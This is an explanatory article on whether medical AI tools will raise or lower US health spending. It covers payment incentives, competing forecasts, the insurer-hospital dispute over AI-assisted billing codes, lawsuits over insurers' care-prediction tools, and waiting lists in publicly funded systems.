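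AI systems could also save money by making some visits unnecessary. Suppose a visit costs $100 for the doctor's time, plus $97 for the tests and referrals in the average doctor's plan. Each avoided visit would save $197. If doctors followed a quarter of the AI's advice, each remaining visit would cost an extra $54, and AI systems would have to eliminate more than a fifth of all visits to break even. If doctors followed all of the advice, AI systems would have to eliminate just over half. Chatbots could also create visits by worrying people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

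### Who earns from an extra test?

Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays separately for each test, visit or procedure, so an extra test brings in revenue for whoever performs it. Under a fixed budget, a clinic receives a set sum for each patient and pays for any tests out of it. Some clinics mix the two, billing for each service but sharing in the savings if total spending stays below a target.

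Suppose a clinic with its own laboratory starts doing the $105 of extra tests per visit, and each set costs the clinic $60 to run.

| How the clinic is paid | Effect on its income over 10,000 visits |
|---|---|
| Fee for each test | $450,000 more |
| Fixed sum per patient | $600,000 less |
| Fee for each test, plus half of any savings | $75,000 less |

In the last row, the clinic earns $45 per visit from the tests but loses $52.50 in shared savings. The two incentives nearly cancel out, so sharing savings would do little to discourage this clinic from testing. A clinic that sends its blood samples to an outside laboratory would earn nothing from the tests but still have to read the results.

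Spending can also grow quickly if insurers pay directly for AI products and base the fee for each use on a clinician's time. Pearson, interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) about a report on paying for health technology, notes that fee-for-service rates generally reflect the time and effort a clinician is expected to spend. But software can deliver a service many times at very little cost each time.

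Coleman argues in *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost* that AI will save money only where lower costs don't conflict with an organisation's own interests. He considers the US health system for military veterans the most promising place to try it. But a budget doesn't automatically prevent waste, and many of that system's patients get low-value tests before cataract operations. The staff who order a test may never notice its effect on the budget.

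### Will AI raise spending or lower it?

In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, published in *NEJM Catalyst*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy predict that AI will probably raise US health spending in the short to medium term and make it grow faster, while improving patients' care and access to it. They consider new drugs, remote monitoring, care for chronic illness, services sold directly to patients, decision support for clinicians, and administrative work.

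Kocher and colleagues blame the payment system and the market. Fee-for-service is still the main way of paying for US care, and a few large organisations dominate many hospital and insurance markets. A hospital with little competition can keep the money it saves through AI instead of lowering its prices. They think AI could slow spending more under value-based payment, which rewards good results or lower costs, and they want regulators to change the incentives. They describe the article as a thought exercise, so it is a reasoned prediction and doesn't measure AI's effect on spending so far.

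*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of savings: wider use of AI could instead cut US health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate covers specific uses of technology that already existed, and assumes that organisations could achieve the savings within five years without making care worse or harder to get. Three of the four researchers worked for the consulting firm McKinsey, and the fourth was the Harvard economist David Cutler.

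The published version, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, says that generative AI would increase the opportunity for savings but leaves generative AI out of the estimate. The chatbots in the cost study are generative AI, so the estimate of $200 billion to $360 billion includes neither the savings that chatbots might bring nor the cost of the extra tests they recommend.

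The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Kocher and colleagues describe what will probably happen under present incentives, while Sahni and colleagues estimated in 2023 what organisations could save if they adopted AI widely, and listed misaligned incentives among the obstacles. Sahni and Cutler published another article with three other researchers in August 2026, and its title also describes the savings as an opportunity: *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending*. Even if savings of $360 billion are possible, insurance premiums may not fall for years.

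One reason is that insurers and hospitals agree on prices in advance. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, considers this one of the most important barriers to passing hospital savings on to consumers. If AI cuts a hospital's cost for a scan from $300 to $200, but the agreed price is $500, the insurer still pays $500 and the hospital keeps the difference.

Company forecasts need similar care, because a company can save money without lowering the country's health spending. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth, a large insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and that the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million. When an insurer saves $500 by automating paperwork, the country saves $500 too, but if the insurer saves it by refusing to pay for a scan that the patient has already had, the hospital or the patient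 loses that amount.

Paperwork is probably where AI could save the most without affecting patients. Administrative work makes up roughly 15% to 25% of US health spending, according to AJMC. Cutting that by a tenth would save $75 billion to $125 billion a year, more than the $54 billion of extra tests and referrals in the illustration. But insurers and hospitals could also use AI to dispute more claims with each other. Christina Silcox of Duke University told Reuters that no one would win such a "bot versus bot" contest.

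### The dispute over billing

Insurers already say that AI is raising their costs, but their complaint is mostly about how hospitals describe care, so it is not evidence that AI has led doctors to order more tests.

After a patient's stay, the hospital turns the record into standard billing codes. Insurers often pay more when the codes describe a sicker patient. Suppose an insurer pays $8,000 for an ordinary birth and $10,000 for a complicated one. If the share of births that a hospital codes as complicated rises from 20% to 30%, the insurer pays $200,000 more per 1,000 births, even if every mother gets the same care as before. AI tools can search records for diagnoses that staff left out, or write fuller notes from a recording of the visit. Insurers call it upcoding when the new codes exaggerate how ill patients are.

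The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents a large group of US insurers, estimated that more aggressive AI-assisted coding may have added about $2.3 billion to spending from April 2022 to March 2025. That averages less than $0.8 billion a year. Of the total, $663 million was for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion was for outpatient care. In September 2026, BCBSA published a further estimate of $942 million over two years. The two estimates may overlap, so adding them together could count some spending twice.

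One of its main examples is anaemia after childbirth. Some hospitals recorded this diagnosis much more often, but BCBSA did not find the increase in treatment it would have expected. The companies that sell the billing tools reply that hospitals had for years failed to document patients' conditions fully, and that the tools correct this. They blame the billing system instead of AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

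The insurers' evidence is consistent with both explanations. HFMA, an association for people who work in health finance, reports that the 10% of hospitals with the larger increases generally started with a lower share of complex cases. A better tool may have helped those hospitals record illness they had been missing, but if their earlier records were accurate, the increase would be upcoding. The lack of extra treatment doesn't prove upcoding, because some conditions, such as mild anaemia, may need only iron tablets.

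The link to AI is also indirect. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* says that the change in coding matches technology companies' public announcements and hospitals' survey answers. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but hospitals could have changed their coding for other reasons at the same time. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, a BCBSA vice president, conceded that some of the increase may be correct coding, though she thought upcoding more likely.

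A better test would be to have independent coders review a sample of records without knowing which hospitals used AI. They could check, for example, whether a patient's blood count supported the diagnosis of anaemia. Nobody has done this yet, and each side has a financial interest in the explanation it prefers.

| Party | Its position | What it has to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | AI coding raises bills without more treatment | Lower payments to hospitals |
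| Makers of billing tools | The tools record illnesses that hospitals used to miss | More sales to hospitals |
| Hospitals | Patients are older and sicker | Higher payments and less scrutiny of their bills |

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated and attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. Sicker patients may account for that growth, but they wouldn't explain why two hospitals with similar patients began to code them differently.

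The consulting firm PwC largely supports the insurers. It expects medical costs for US employers to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation tools as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). However, PwC's evidence comes partly from a survey of insurers, nearly 70% of whom ranked these tools among the top three trends raising costs (Olsen, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*, 2026). Labour and supplies still account for more of the increase than AI does, according to Fortune (2026).

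PwC attributes the effect of AI mainly to higher payments per claim, and much less to patients using more services. The cost study raises the possibility that AI could also increase the number of services. The two effects could reinforce each other. For example, the blood counts in the AI systems' usual panel would detect more mild anaemia, which a coding tool could then add to the bill. A test might therefore raise spending by more than its own price.

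### Whom do the tools work for?

A company that sets up a medical AI system has to decide, at least implicitly, how much weight to give to cost. Owens and Bettelheim say the question is whom the tools work for. Wachter warned that doing everything for each patient would lead to bankruptcy, but he thinks making cost-effectiveness the default would be just as dangerous politically. Talk of "AI death panels", he writes, would return "within a week". The phrase "death panels" dates from 2009, when opponents of US health reform falsely claimed that officials would decide who deserved care.

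Wachter proposes that the tools show clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs. For a patient with a cough, a tool might list a return visit and a chest X-ray, with the cost of each and the chance of missing something. Clinicians could then compare the options more easily, but a clinic that earns money from X-rays would still have a financial incentive to prefer the X-ray.

Two lawsuits show what patients fear when insurers have an incentive to provide less care. Both involve Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide Medicare coverage, so insurers keep more money when members use less care. Patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using it in coverage decisions. The other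 suit accuses Humana of applying a standard recovery time to people who needed longer. Courts have not yet established whether the accusations are true. The tools predict recovery rather than write care plans, but an insurer could plausibly make similar use of a chatbot that recommends less care.

Owens and Bettelheim also mention an older hospital algorithm based on spending, which could overlook Black patients who had more chronic illness and needed more care. Its developers later worked with researchers to reduce the bias. A patient's past bills may be low because they were healthy or because they couldn't get care, and an AI system that learns from those bills to save money can easily confuse the two.

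### Where the limit is a queue

Many publicly funded health systems have a fixed budget and a limited number of scanners and specialists. If doctors there followed more AI recommendations, spending might hardly change at first, but other patients would wait longer. Ranji similarly warns that in the United States, AI might speed up one person's diagnosis and "delay everyone else's".

A small increase in referrals can have a large effect when a service is almost full. Suppose a hospital can scan 100 patients a week and doctors refer 95.

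| Increase in referrals | Referrals per week | Patients waiting after a year | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | No growing queue | Short |
| 10% | 104.5 | 234 | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 123.5 | 1,222 | 12 weeks |

The hospital performs at most 100 scans a week in every row, so the extra recommendations add little to its spending. Instead, patients wait longer, including those whose doctors referred them for good reasons. If the government buys another scanner to reduce the delay, spending rises.

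Doctors in these systems are often salaried, as most are in Spain's public service, so they have less to gain from an extra test than doctors who are paid a fee for it. They can still order one out of caution or habit. Redacción Médica's *La incertidumbre que el algoritmo no puede manejar* ("The uncertainty that the algorithm cannot handle", 2026) presents the cost study to Spanish doctors as a contrast between AI and medical judgement. It says that AI recommends care "up to" three times as expensive as what doctors recommend, but three times was the average.

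Two retired Spanish doctors raised a more basic objection. Gérvas and Pérez-Fernández (2025), in *En la actividad sanitaria, la “inteligencia artificial” puede llevar a hacer bien*, argue that AI may help doctors do many things well that they shouldn't do at all. Their deliberately absurd example is a health service that removes everybody's ears at birth, which would be wrong even if it were done skilfully and without complications.

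The same objection applies to using AI to shorten queues. AI that helps a hospital read scans faster can let it see more patients each week, but the benefit disappears if other AI systems fill the extra appointments with people who don't need a scan. Putting urgent patients first would protect some of them, but it would work less well if AI-written referrals made too many patients sound urgent.
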